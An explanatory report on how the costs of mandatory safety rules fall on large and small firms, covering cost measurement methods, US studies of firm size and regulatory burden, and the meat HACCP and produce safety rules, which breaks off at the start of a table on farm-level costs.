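# Who bears the cost of mandatory safety rules: large and small firms, domestic and foreign producers, and AI developers

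## What a safety regime requires and what its costs consist of

Governments require the makers of food, chemicals, medical devices, children's products and, more recently, artificial intelligence to take precautions and to show that they have taken them. These duties, together with the inspectors and penalties that enforce them, form a safety regime. The same rule can cost one firm a tenth of its sales and another a fraction of a percent, even if both comply fully. Much of the difference arises because some of the work a rule requires is the same whether a firm sells a little or a lot.

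Compliance cost here means what a producer spends or forgoes because of a rule, beyond what it would have spent or forgone anyway. For example, a dairy that already tests every tank because its supermarket customers require it bears no new cost when the law starts to require the same tests.

### What regimes demand

Most regimes combine several of the demands below. The right-hand column gives the usual pattern, which the wording of a particular rule can change.

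| Demand | What the producer does | How the cost behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Keeps the product or process within a limit, such as a maximum level of bacteria | Redesign once, then often dearer materials in every unit |
| Written plan | Identifies hazards and sets out how staff control them | Mostly fixed, with occasional revisions |
| Records | Logs temperatures, batch numbers, complaints | Recurs; grows partly with output |
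| Testing | Samples each batch, or each product design | Grows with output if per batch; fixed if per design |
| Inspection or audit | Receives an official or a private auditor and corrects faults | Recurs; roughly fixed for a given site |
| Approval before sale | Submits evidence and waits for an answer | One-off for each product, plus the cost of delay |
| Incident reports | Tells the authority about injuries or failures | Small fixed cost of being ready, then depends on events |

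In many food plants, the written safety plan follows HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a system in which the plant identifies hazards and monitors the steps that control them. Testing, auditing and certification are called conformity assessment when they are used to show that a product or producer meets a standard.

Laws on artificial intelligence impose some of the same requirements, including written plans and incident reports. They apply mainly to frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, though each law has its own test for which developers it covers. The test is often based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which lawmakers use as a proxy for capability. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its numerical parameters, so that anyone can download,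 run and modify it. The developer may earn nothing from most of that use.

### The kinds of cost

The OECD (2014), an organisation of mostly high-income countries, advises officials to look for six kinds of spending when they estimate what a rule will cost business: learning what the rule says and assigning the work, wages for the staff who do it, their share of rent and management costs, any new equipment, any costlier materials, and fees for outside experts.

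Some of this spending happens once and some recurs. To compare a one-off cost with annual sales, analysts spread it over the useful life of what was bought. The British government's method, which the OECD reproduces, divides the present value of the cost by an annuity factor, (1+r)/r × [1 − 1/(1+r)^t], where r is the discount rate and t the number of years. At 5% over ten years the factor is about 8.1, so a $100,000 machine costs about $12,300 a year. If the firm closes after two years and cannot resell the machine, the cost is about $51,200 a year.

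A compliance cost is fixed if it does not grow with output and variable if it does, regardless of whether it recurs. An annual audit recurs but is a fixed cost, because an auditor's day costs the same however much the plant produces. A metal detector is a one-off purchase but can be a variable cost, because a plant with six production lines may need six of them.

Safety rules also impose indirect costs, which this report takes to mean losses that no one bills the firm for. A product may wait eight months for approval, a firm may drop a slow-selling item because the test would cost more than the item earns, or a founder may spend a day a week on paperwork. Other sources use the term differently. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who assess new laws, reserves "indirect" for costs that fall on people the rule does not target, and classes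 waiting and delay as "hassle costs". The Commission's officials mostly leave hassle costs out of their analyses because the category lacks a clear definition. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, listed what US agencies typically counted when they forecast the cost of environmental rules. The agencies always included capital and operating spending, sometimes included waiting time, and never included disrupted production or diverted management attention. These omissions could be large for a firm of eight people whose manager also handles compliance.

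### The cost-to-sales ratio

The usual measure for comparing firms of different size is the cost-to-sales ratio, annual compliance cost divided by annual sales. Let F be the fixed cost per year, S annual sales and v the variable cost per dollar of sales. The firm's total cost is F + vS, and dividing by S gives:

cost-to-sales ratio = F/S + v

Suppose a rule costs every firm a fixed F = $50,000 a year plus v = 0.2% of its sales. (All figures in this example are invented.) A firm with sales of $500,000 pays $51,000, or 10.2% of its sales, while a firm with sales of $50 million pays $150,000, or 0.3%. The larger firm pays about three times as much, but its cost as a share of sales is one thirty-fourth of the smaller firm's. A cost is regressive if, like this one, its ratio to sales falls as firms get larger. The fixed and variable parts are equal at sales of $25 million, and the fixed part is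 larger below that level.

Lawmakers can use the same formula to calculate how much relief would help each firm. Halving F would lower the small firm's cost to 5.2% and the large firm's to 0.25%. Abolishing v would save each firm 0.2 percentage points, which would make little difference to the small one.

Real fixed costs are rarely the same for every firm, though, and they depend heavily on what the duty applies to. If the rule requires a plan for each plant and the $50 million firm runs twenty plants, its fixed cost is $1 million and its ratio is 2.2%, still well below 10.2% but no longer negligible. If the rule requires an approval for each product, a large firm with many slow-selling products resembles a collection of small firms.

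### How analysts measure the cost

The most common cost figures are forecasts that agencies make before a rule takes effect. The European Commission describes a typical procedure, in which officials list the activities that the rule requires, count the firms, estimate the time that a "normally efficient business" would need, subtract what firms would have done anyway, and multiply to get a total. According to the OECD, officials are often more likely to make large errors in the number of firms than in the cost per firm. The Commission also asks officials to consider splitting firms by size. If they don't split them, the average can be far from any firm's actual costs. For example, ten of the small firms above and one of the large firms together have sales of $55 million and costs of $660,000, or 1.2% of sales. That is four times the large firm's ratio and about a ninth of each small firm's.

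Harrington and colleagues compared forecasts of what rules would cost with later studies of actual costs for 25 rules, most of them American, on the environment and workplace safety. Twelve forecasts of total cost were too high and six were too low, with a forecast generally counted as accurate if it was within 25% of the later figure. Forecasts were often too high because agencies had failed to foresee cheaper technology. In other cases agencies had overestimated how much pollution the rule would remove, so both the cost to firms and the benefit to the public were smaller than forecast. Weak compliance could have the same effect. The two main US agencies in the sample, one for the environment and one for workplace safety, underestimated the cost per unit of reduction about as often as they overestimated it. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, which made 34 newer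 comparisons, also found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs and benefits.

So cost forecasts probably run somewhat high, but a common summary measure, the average ratio of forecast to actual cost, exaggerates the bias. If one forecast is double the actual cost and another is half, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two errors are proportionally equal and opposite. The evidence is also thin. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) reviewed 28 peer-reviewed studies covering 13 regulations of the US Environmental Protection Agency, so applying the result to food or AI is a guess. Even a correct total for an industry does not show how the cost is divided among its members.

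Plant surveys come closer to answering that question, because researchers can ask each manager what the plant spent and then sort the answers by plant size. Managers have information that officials lack, but they also have a reason to overstate costs, since a government may drop a rule that looks too expensive, as the OECD warns; consumer groups that campaign for a rule have the opposite incentive. Even honest answers are hard to compare, because firms differ widely in what they book as overhead. Surveys also miss plants that closed because of the rule. The National Association of Manufacturers (2023), a US trade association, combined a survey of manufacturers with a sum of agency estimates to estimate the cost of all federal regulation. Because the association is an interested party, its estimate needs checking against other sources before anyone treats it as a measurement.

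Firms sometimes have reason to understate the cost of a rule. A firm may gain from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, and it would then do better to make the rule look cheap. Economists call backing such a rule "raising rivals' costs". Harrington and colleagues offer the chemical company du Pont as a possible case. It held patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the phase-out of CFCs as a chance to gain market share. Early estimates of the cost of the phase-out were nonetheless too high.

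A third method estimates the costs that managers do not report. Economists estimate a cost function, an equation that relates a plant's total cost to its output, the prices it pays and its reported spending on compliance. If total cost rises by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of reported spending, the rule has hidden costs such as disrupted production. If it rises by less, the spending has saved money elsewhere in the plant. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of the steel industry that found increases of as much as $12 per reported dollar, and a study of eleven industries that found an increase of 80 cents. The method relies on survey data, so errors in the answers affect its estimates. It also works only for large bundles of regulations, because firms report their spending in bundles.

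Compliance costs can also be estimated from payroll records instead of questionnaires. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, uses staff occupations to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for regulatory tasks. An OECD working paper, *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, takes a similar approach to the United States, Europe and Australia. Firms have no motive to exaggerate in these data, but job titles do not show whether a clerk works on food safety or tax. The estimates are also shares of wages rather than sales, so where wages are a fifth of sales, 3% of the wage bill is 0.6% of sales. Wages leave out machines, materials, lost sales, and outside lawyers and auditors. Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys that put outside advisers at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but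 these are sector averages, and a small firm with no specialist of its own may well buy in more.

All four methods require an estimate of what firms would have done without the rule, which is difficult because nobody can observe this before or after the event. The calculation is easy once that baseline is known. In an OECD example, 1,000 firms already file four reports a year at $200 each and must now file twelve. The twelve reports cost $2.4 million, but only the extra eight, or $1.6 million, are due to the new rule. Officials will understate the cost if they assume that firms are already careful, as they may do because the firms that attend consultations tend to be the careful ones. They will overstate it if they attribute every safety expense to the rule.

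The cost of a rule that affects equipment depends heavily on timing. A rule that makes a firm replace a worn-out machine only brings forward a purchase the firm would have made anyway. Several Australian states first tightened their rules on commercial tanning, which made many salons buy new equipment, and then banned the business. The salons were left with nearly new machines they could no longer use, so the OECD attributes a high cost to the ban.

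The choice of baseline can also change who appears to bear the burden. If the $50 million firm would have spent $140,000 of its $150,000 to satisfy its customers or insurer anyway, the rule adds only $10,000 to its costs, or 0.02% of sales. A small firm that would have done none of the work still pays the full 10.2%.

### Who pays first and who bears the cost

A regulated firm may recover the money it spends on compliance. The Smart Prosperity Institute (2015), a Canadian research group, distinguishes the initial incidence of a regulation, which falls on the regulated firm, from the costs that reach consumers and other industries through higher prices. Workers and suppliers can also bear part of the cost if the firm cuts back.

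If the government charges a plant for inspections, the OECD treats the fee as a transfer from producer to taxpayer that leaves the total cost of the regime unchanged. The fee is still a cost to the plant, and a flat fee is regressive. A fee of $1,000 a year is 0.2% of sales for the small firm in the example and 0.002% for the large one.

How much of a cost a firm can pass on depends in part on how readily customers stop buying when the price rises, and on the kind of cost. A variable cost makes each additional unit more expensive to produce, so every seller wants to charge more. A fixed cost does not, so it gives a firm no reason to change its price in the short run. It reaches buyers mainly when some producers leave the market and the rest face less competition. Competitors' costs also limit how much a firm can pass on. Suppose the large firm raises its prices by 0.3%, enough to recover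 everything it spends on the rule, and sales volumes stay the same. The small firm sells the same goods to the same customers, so it can raise its prices by no more than that. It recovers 0.3% of its sales and remains 9.9% short.

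## Firm size and compliance costs across the economy

In the invented example above, regulation burdens the smallest firms most, but the example assumes that every firm must follow the rule. Real rules often exempt small firms or have lighter requirements for them, so data are needed to test the claim, often made by business groups, that regulation always burdens the smallest firms most. The main studies are American, and their findings differ on which firms pay most.

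### The estimate behind the claim

Many of the figures in circulation come from Crain and Crain (2010), in *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms*, a report for the Office of Advocacy of the US Small Business Administration. They estimated what federal regulation cost in 2008 per employee, for firms of three sizes:

| Type of rule | Fewer than 20 staff | 20 to 499 staff | 500 or more staff |
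|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (trade barriers, limits on products and prices) | $4,120 | $4,750 | $5,835 |
| Environmental | $4,101 | $1,294 | $883 |
| Tax paperwork | $1,584 | $760 | $517 |
| Workplace safety and health, homeland security | $781 | $650 | $520 |
| All federal rules | $10,585 | $7,454 | $7,755 |

On these figures, the smallest firms pay 36% more per employee than the largest. Crain and Crain attribute the gap to fixed costs, since a firm with five employees has to spend roughly as much on a rule as a firm with 500. In *Four Distinctions* (2020), the NFIB, a small-business lobby, cites a later estimate by the same economists for the National Association of Manufacturers. That estimate puts the gap at 30%, with different size limits.

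Most criticism has focused on the total of $1.75 trillion a year, especially the $1.236 trillion for economic rules. Crain and Crain based the second figure on a World Bank index of "regulatory quality", which combines expert ratings with surveys of business people. They compared rich countries and estimated that one point on the index was associated with a 9.4% difference in GDP per head. The United States scored 1.579. Crain and Crain treated 2.5 as the score of a country with minimal regulation, and the gap of 0.921 points implied a loss of 8.7% of GDP.

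Aart Kraay, one of the economists who built the index, objected that it measures how good people think a country's regulation is, not how strict it is. Finland and Sweden score higher than the United States. He also noted that the index has no maximum. The Congressional Research Service calculated in *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* that the same formula gives $448 billion if the comparison is with Ireland, the top scorer. Crain and Crain did not share their data, so the Service ran a similar regression on similar data and found no discernible effect of the index on GDP. *Setting the Record Straight* (Shapiro, Ruttenberg and Goodwin 2011), a critique from a think tank that defends regulation, added that the economic category may count some environmental and safety rules twice. Crain and Crain replied that the index does track strictness in practice, and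 that 2.5 was the best available approximation to the benchmark they needed.

I think these objections are fatal to the total, but they do little damage to the claim about firm size.

Crain and Crain found that economic rules are the only type that costs small firms less per employee than large ones. Leaving those rules out therefore widens the gap, with the smallest firms paying about $6,470 per employee and the largest $1,920. The claim that small firms bear higher costs per employee depends mostly on environmental rules, which cost the smallest firms $3,218 more per employee than the largest. That is more than the whole gap of $2,830 for all rules combined. If environmental rules cost every firm the same per employee, the smallest firms would pay about $390 less per employee than the largest.

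### Pollution control by plant size

In *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses*, Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013) tested the claim about environmental rules against what manufacturers reported spending. (Two of the three worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes many of these rules.) They used 321,526 yearly plant records from Census Bureau surveys between 1974 and 2005, and divided each plant's operating spending on pollution control by its output.

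They found the opposite of what Crain and Crain had estimated. Plants with 1,000 or more staff spent $1.91 to $5.49 more per $1,000 of output than plants with fewer than 50 staff, after adjustment for industry, state and year. The largest plants also spent more per employee, so the choice of measure does not explain the disagreement. Some of the gap between large and small plants reflects the plant's age and whether it belongs to a larger company, and adjusting for both lowers the range to $1.34 to $4.41.

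The range is wide because many plants reported spending nothing, including 51% of the smallest and 5% of the largest. A plant that reported zero may have had no pollution to control, or it may have had costs it did not report. The low estimate assumes that every zero is correct. The high estimate assumes that every plant reporting zero spent something, and uses a statistical model to estimate how much. Becker and colleagues argue that the true figure is somewhere between the two.

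Among plants that reported spending, small size was less of an advantage. When the economists treated the zeros as true and measured size on a logarithmic scale, these plants' spending per dollar of output fell as they got larger. When the economists sorted plants into six size groups, it fell and then rose. Much of the small plants' advantage therefore seems to come from those that spent nothing.

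Becker and colleagues conclude that lighter rules, laxer enforcement or both outweigh the fixed costs that small plants face, but their data cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of enforcement. They also quote the economist Winston Harrington, who had examined an earlier report in the series that Crain and Crain continued. He called its claim that larger firms control pollution more cheaply "utterly without foundation". He noted that the report relied on the result for firm size measured by employees and ignored the result for sales, which suggested the opposite.

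### An index built from payrolls

Pollution control is only one kind of regulation. The payroll study by Trebbi and colleagues covers federal, state and local rules of every kind, in nearly all private industries. They built their index, the share of a firm's wage bill that pays for regulatory work, in four steps:

1. They searched O*NET, a database that describes each American occupation in about 22 one-sentence tasks. Of its 19,636 tasks, they picked out those that mention regulation directly or use one of 34 looser terms, such as "statute" or "compliance". They then read the matches and removed false ones, such as "code" in the sense of computer code. That left 829 tasks.
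2. They gave each task a score of up to 1. A task that matched only a looser term started at 0.75. If a task listed six activities and only one concerned regulation, it kept a sixth of its score.
3. They averaged the scores of each occupation's tasks, giving more weight to the more important ones. Compliance officers came out at 0.343, which the economists read as 34.3% of their working hours.
4. They multiplied each occupation's score by what a workplace pays the people in that occupation, added up the results and divided by the total wage bill. The wages came from a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces, for 2002 to 2014.

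In symbols, with r for an occupation's score and w for what the workplace pays people in that occupation:

index = 100 × Σ(r × w) / Σw

A hypothetical plant has a wage bill of $2 million. It pays one compliance officer $80,000, of which 34.3%, or $27,440, counts as regulatory. It pays two technicians a total of $120,000, and their occupation's score of 0.10 adds $12,000. If nobody else does regulatory work, the index is $39,440 / $2,000,000, or about 2%.

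The average firm spends 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory work by the strictest definition and 3.33% by the broadest, which counts all 829 tasks in full and adds tax work. By the strictest definition, half of firms spend less than 0.9%, while about one in 200 spends more than 10%. As a rough check on these figures, *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, estimates that federal paperwork takes up 3.2% of US working hours.

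The index also responds to changes in the law. It rose at drug manufacturers after the Food and Drug Administration tightened its safety and manufacturing rules in 2007 and 2008, but stayed flat at other chemical firms. It fell in oil and gas extraction after Congress relaxed environmental rules in 2005.

### The inverted U

The index rises until firms have about 500 employees and then falls, a pattern economists call an inverted U, so regulation does not always weigh most on the smallest firms. Firms with about 500 employees spend a 47% larger share of their wage bill on regulatory work than the smallest firms, and an 18% larger share than the largest. The largest firms' share is therefore about a quarter larger than that of the smallest.

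The curve still appears in comparisons within the same industry and state, though it is less pronounced in manufacturing and utilities than in finance or retail. When Trebbi and colleagues follow the same firms over time, the peak stays near 500 employees, but the rise towards it is only about a fifth as large. Much of the curve may therefore reflect differences between kinds of firm rather than changes within a firm as it grows.

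Trebbi and colleagues consider three possible explanations for the shape of the curve. Fixed costs favour large firms, which can afford specialists and keep them busy. The share of regulatory work done by specialists is almost three times as high in firms with 5,000 employees as in firms with 50. Lighter rules for small firms, known as regulatory tiering, would explain the rising part of the curve. Uneven enforcement would also explain it, if inspectors rarely visit small firms and those firms comply less as a result.

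To separate requirements from enforcement, the economists looked at twelve federal agencies over three-year periods. They measured changes in requirements by the hours of work each agency expected its new and repealed rules to add or save, and changes in enforcement by the change in the number of agency staff in regulatory jobs. They estimated how exposed each industry was to each agency, and checked which regulatory tasks firms spent more on after each kind of change. About half of the tasks (49%) responded more to requirements and 16% more to enforcement. The remaining 35% showed no clear difference, so the economists split them equally between the two.

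The smallest firms spent about 1.1% of their wage bill on regulatory work, and firms with around 500 employees spent 1.67%, a gap of 0.57 percentage points. Tasks that respond to requirements account for 0.55 points of that gap, or 97%, while spending on enforcement-related tasks hardly varies with firm size. Firms with fewer than 20 employees also reacted less to new requirements than firms with 750 or more, as they would if many of the new rules did not apply to them.

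This is good evidence for tiering, but it does not rule out uneven enforcement, because the number of staff at an agency does not show which firms they inspect. A small firm that ignores a rule because no inspector ever comes spends little on the tasks the rule requires, and under this method that low spending may be mistaken for lighter requirements. The twelve agencies also do not include state and local inspectors or the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission.

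### Costs that the index misses

The index assumes that people in the same occupation do the same mix of tasks in every firm, but a production manager in a small firm may also handle the permits. Trebbi and colleagues checked this assumption with 14 million job advertisements and found that mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large firms did, even within one occupation. This only partly answers the objection, because job advertisements don't cover paperwork that owners do themselves. If the owners draw no wage, those hours don't appear in the wage bill either.

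The index leaves out spending on outside advisers and buildings, as well as the profit firms forgo when rules make an investment too risky. It also does not separate out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which is heaviest for new small firms. Most of these gaps probably make small firms' costs look lower than they are, though nobody has measured by how much.

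Firms that never opened are missing from these data and from the pollution survey. Becker and colleagues warn that rules are sometimes stricter for new plants than for existing ones, and that the equipment the rules require may deter small firms from entering. They cite a 2000 study by Dean, Brown and Stango that found fewer new small businesses in industries with high pollution-control costs. Existing small firms may therefore spend relatively little on regulation partly because those that would have had to spend a lot never opened.

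### When the pattern reverses

Fixed costs and exemptions can together produce an inverted U even if every firm that must comply faces the same rule. In the earlier example, compliance costs $50,000 plus 0.2% of sales. If the law exempts firms with sales below $1 million, the firm with sales of $500,000 pays nothing, a firm with sales of $5 million pays $60,000, or 1.2% of sales, and the firm with sales of $50 million still pays 0.3%. The burden is heaviest for the mid-sized firm, but it is as regressive as before among firms that must comply.

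The payroll and pollution studies fit this account. Compliance tends to cost small firms more relative to their size when a rule applies equally to all firms, but the pattern can reverse when small firms are exempt or do not comply. Crain and Crain's fixed-cost argument is sound for rules that apply equally to all firms, but they were wrong to extend it to environmental regulation as a whole, where about half of the smallest plants report no spending.

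The payroll index combines safety rules with many others, including rules on banking, employment and the sale of shares, while the pollution survey covers only pollution control, so neither is much help in estimating the cost of a particular safety rule. A food or toy rule that requires a written plan from every producer, without exemptions, can cost the smallest firms the largest share of their sales, even though those firms spend the smallest share of their wages on regulation overall.

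## Meat, poultry and fresh produce rules

The American meat and poultry rule of 1996 requires nearly every plant to have a written safety plan, including some that slaughter only one or two animals a week. Economists have measured the rule's cost plant by plant, and their results at first seem to conflict. Farms that grow fresh fruit and vegetables did not have to follow a comparable federal rule until 2018, and their main cost figures are forecasts.

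### What the meat rule requires

Before 1996, inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), a branch of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), mainly checked carcasses for visible signs of disease and could not see bacteria. In 1992 and 1993, four children died in an *E. coli* outbreak at Jack in the Box restaurants, and the 1996 rule was part of the government's response.

Under the rule, every plant must follow standard cleaning procedures and run a HACCP plan. Slaughter plants must also test for *E. coli*, and plants that slaughter animals or grind raw meat must meet limits on *Salmonella*. FSIS does the *Salmonella* testing. If a plant fails, FSIS reviews its HACCP plan in depth, according to the agricultural economics magazine Choices (2005).

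A HACCP plan has seven steps. A plant that cooks hams might go through them like this:

1. Assess the hazards. Bacteria on the raw pork could survive cooking.
2. Find the critical control points, where safety is at risk. The oven is one.
3. Set a limit for each point. The centre of every ham must reach a certain temperature.
4. Monitor each point. A worker measures the temperature of hams from every batch.
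5. Decide what to do when something goes wrong. The plant cooks the batch again or throws it away.
6. Keep records. The worker logs each reading.
7. Verify that the system works. A supervisor checks the thermometers and the logs.

HACCP planning is mostly a fixed cost, while the costs of monitoring and record-keeping grow with the number of batches. Costs also rise with the number of products. *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit* (Hooker, Nayga and Siebert, 2002) notes that the rule requires a HACCP system for each product or process, so a plant that also makes sausages and jerky repeats much of the work. USDA expected a very small plant to need 2.29 plans on average.

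### What plants spent and what the government had expected

*Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (Ollinger, Moore and Chandran, 2004) gives the fullest figures. It draws on a 2001–2002 survey of 1,725 plants whose main business was making meat or poultry products, of which 996 replied. Respondents reported what their plants had bought because of the rule and how much extra labour they needed. The economists priced that labour at average industry wages and scaled the results up to the whole industry.

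Plants had invested an estimated $570 million to comply and were spending about $380 million more each year. Spread over ten years at 5%, the investment comes to about $70 million a year. That brings the total to roughly $450 million a year, compared with the less than $50 million FSIS had forecast.

Ollinger and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what FSIS counted. Its forecast covered planning, record-keeping, testing and a small amount of equipment. It left out what turned out to be the expensive parts, which were the wages of the extra workers plants needed to stay in compliance and most of the cost of bringing buildings and equipment up to standard. The average cattle slaughter plant spent $6,800 on writing its plans and $281,500 on property and equipment. It then spent about $98,600 a year on extra production and quality-control labour and $111,500 a year on other items.

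Some government forecasts for this rule were too high. FSIS expected a very small plant to spend $5,028 on training, while the Texas firms that Hooker and colleagues surveyed put the cost at about $2,025. USDA economists had projected costs of $623 million a year, well above what the later survey implies. But the official forecast for meat was too low by a factor of about nine, whereas Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts for environmental and workplace rules were more often too high than too low.

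The survey's dollar figures also leave out the rule's effects on yield (the amount of saleable meat from each animal or batch) and shelf life, which may be large. About a quarter of plants thought the rule had reduced their yield, and only 2% thought it had improved it. But 30% reported a longer shelf life and 1% a shorter one.

### Small and large plants

The table gives the average cost from the same survey, in cents per pound of output, for the smallest and largest fifths of plants.

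| Type of plant | Yearly cost, smallest | Yearly cost, largest | One-off cost, smallest | One-off cost, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle slaughter | 2.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Hog slaughter | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Poultry slaughter | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Cooked meat, no slaughter | 1.8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Raw meat, no slaughter | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Ollinger and colleagues call the one-off costs "fixed" and the yearly costs "variable". By the definitions used earlier, both columns mix fixed and variable costs. The one-off costs include equipment, which larger plants need more of, and the yearly costs include a plan review, which recurs whatever the plant's output.

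If the one-off cost is again spread over ten years at 5%, the smallest cattle plants paid about 3.0 cents per pound each year and the largest about 0.9 cents. The smallest fifth of these plants produced an average of 186,000 pounds a year and the largest fifth 260 million. Some of the averages are based on few plants, only nine for large poultry slaughterers, but small plants paid more per pound than large ones in all five plant types.

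Earlier safety work could explain part of the gap. Plants that had identified their critical control points and tested their products before 1996 had less left to do, and larger plants were somewhat more likely to have done both. Cattle slaughter plants with an earlier control programme had roughly half the yearly cost of those without one. But among cattle plants without one, the smaller half still paid 3.6 cents a pound a year and the larger half 1.6 cents, so earlier programmes explain only some of the difference.

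The survey probably understates how hard the rule was on the smallest businesses. It left out the thousands of inspected plants that handle meat as a sideline, and it could not reach plants that had already closed.

These costs are small as a share of what consumers pay, because large plants produce most of the meat. The average cattle plant paid 2.2 cents a pound a year, but the average pound of beef cost only 0.33 cents more a year to process, since about 90% of it came from the largest fifth of plants. Ollinger and colleagues infer that the price of ordinary cuts would hardly change, while specialised products such as cut-to-order beef might cost 2 or 3 cents a pound more. They expected the greatest pressure on mid-sized plants, which compete with the largest plants in the same products but are too small to match their costs. These are predictions from costs, because the survey did not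 track prices.

### Plants with many products

Small meat plants often make a wide range of products, which may raise their compliance costs as much as their size does. In *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation*, Ollinger and Moore (2009) used data from a national survey of plants and concluded that the rule favours large, specialised plants over small, diversified ones. Moore had also led the 2004 survey, so its results and theirs are probably not independent.

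Hooker and colleagues sent questionnaires to 137 makers of smoked meats in Texas in the spring of 1999 and got usable answers from 71. Most had fewer than ten employees or sales below $2.5 million, which made them "very small" under the rule. The firms estimated the cost of the rule at just under 5 cents a pound on average, with answers ranging from 2 to 20 cents.

In one version of the economists' analysis, each additional type of prepared product was associated with costs about a quarter of a cent higher per pound. Very small firms and firms that planned to stop selling inspected meat reported costs 2.8 to 4.7 cents a pound higher than firms that had already complied. After the economists accounted for that gap, staff numbers and sales made no further difference to the cost.

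The rule did not apply to very small plants until January 2000, so most of them were guessing what it would cost, while the small plants were reporting what they had spent. This weakens the comparison, because a gap between the two groups could come from size or from owners overestimating the cost. The group that had already complied also had only about ten firms.

About 27% of firms expected to drop some products because of the rule, and the average across all firms was 1.2 products. Firms that were expanding their plants or hiring staff were more likely to expect this, perhaps because they were concentrating on their most profitable lines. Very small firms were less likely than small ones to say they would drop products. Hooker and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that very small firms may have underestimated how much they would have to cut.

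### Why one study found no gap

Ollinger and Mueller (2003), in *Managing for Safer Food*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that sanitation and process control made up about the same share of costs in large and small plants. If anything, better performance raised costs slightly more in large plants, though the difference was statistically clear only in poultry processing.

Ollinger and Mueller used data from before the 1996 rule, when plants had to carry out sanitation and control tasks such as keeping raw meat away from finished products. They measured a plant's effort by the share of these tasks it skipped or did badly. Using a cost function, they estimated that halving that share raised a plant's total costs by an average of 1.2% across eight industries, although costs fell slightly in cattle slaughter and by 1.5% in cured and cooked pork.

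The cost of these tasks grew with plant size, as one would expect, since cleaning takes longer in a bigger building. The 1996 rule added work that increases less with size, such as writing a plan for every product. A finding about the old tasks is therefore weak evidence of how the whole new programme affected plants of different sizes.

Ollinger and Mueller also measured cost as a share of a plant's total costs, while the 2004 survey measured it in cents per pound. Large plants spend less to produce each pound, so the same share of total costs is a higher cost per pound in a small plant. If a small plant's total costs are $2 a pound and a large plant's are $1, a share of 0.5% is 1 cent a pound for the small plant and half a cent for the large one. But this difference in units could hardly account for the threefold gap in the survey.

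Before projecting the cost of the 1996 rule, Ollinger and Mueller checked that plants that did well on the old tasks also tended to do well on the new ones. They estimated that the rule would raise production costs by about 1.1%, or 0.4 cents a pound for poultry and 1.2 cents for beef. They also estimated that wholesale prices would rise by about 1%, which, like the price prediction in the survey, was a projection from costs. A 1.1% rise in costs can still hurt a plant, because animals make up between half and four-fifths of its costs and it has little control over their price. The rise equals between 2.2% and 5.5% of its other costs.

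The estimated cost depends heavily on assumptions. Another economist, John Antle, also estimated a cost function but used a much broader measure of product quality. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, which published the Ollinger and Mueller study, he estimated that the rule cost slaughter plants 0.3 to 1.9 cents a pound if meat was already 90% safe when the rule was introduced, and 2.3 to 17 cents if it was only 50% safe. Ollinger and Mueller believe that Antle's measure overstates the cost, because quality includes things unrelated to health, and that their own understates it, because it leaves out some of what plants do for safety.

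Ollinger and Moore found in a 2009 study that, except in chicken slaughter, processing tasks the government prescribed cost 160% to 500% more than letting plants choose their own technology to meet a standard. *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food Safety Regulation*, a 2008 working paper, found that prescribed tasks were the most expensive component of the rule, and that safety measures plants took for private reasons cost nearly as much as direct regulation.

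Prescribed tasks may be especially awkward for small plants. In the 2004 survey, large plants relied more on equipment and testing, while small ones relied on manual cleaning and changes to how they operated. A rule that prescribes the method can prevent a plant from using a cheaper one.

The evidence that the meat rule cost small plants more per pound is fairly strong. It rests mainly on the national survey, because the Texas study is small and the 2003 study dealt with different tasks.

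### What the Produce Rule makes farms do

The Food Safety Modernization Act became law in January 2011 after a series of outbreaks, including one in 2006 from contaminated spinach. The Produce Rule made under it regulates farm practices directly, while a companion rule requires HACCP-like plans from businesses that process or pack food. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) forecast that the Produce Rule would cost American farms $368 million a year:

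| Area | What the farm must do | Forecast cost ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Train them in hygiene; have them wash and dry their hands at certain times | 216 |
| Equipment and buildings | Sanitise them, especially surfaces that touch food | 84 |
| Paperwork | Learn the rule and keep records | 32 |
| Water | Test it several times a year and keep *E. coli* within limits | 16 |
| Animals | Check the growing area for droppings and prevent contamination | 11 |
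| Sprouts | Treat seeds; test for *Listeria* and other bacteria | 6 |
| Manure and compost | Keep raw manure off the produce; use compost that meets bacterial limits | 1 |
| Other | | 2 |

The rule does not cover crops that people rarely eat raw, such as potatoes and asparagus. Farms with produce sales of $25,000 or less are exempt, and many small farms that sell mainly to local buyers are partly exempt.

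### The forecast by farm size

The FDA estimated average costs for only three sizes of fully regulated farm. *Estimated Costs for Fruit and Vegetable Producers To Comply* (Bovay, Ferrier and Zhen, 2018) combined those estimates with records of individual farms from the 2012 Census of Agriculture to produce more detailed estimates. The table shows the results for the rule in full effect. The average sales column is derived by dividing the cost by its share of sales.

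| Annual produce sales | Average cost per year | Cost as a share of sales | Average sales (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
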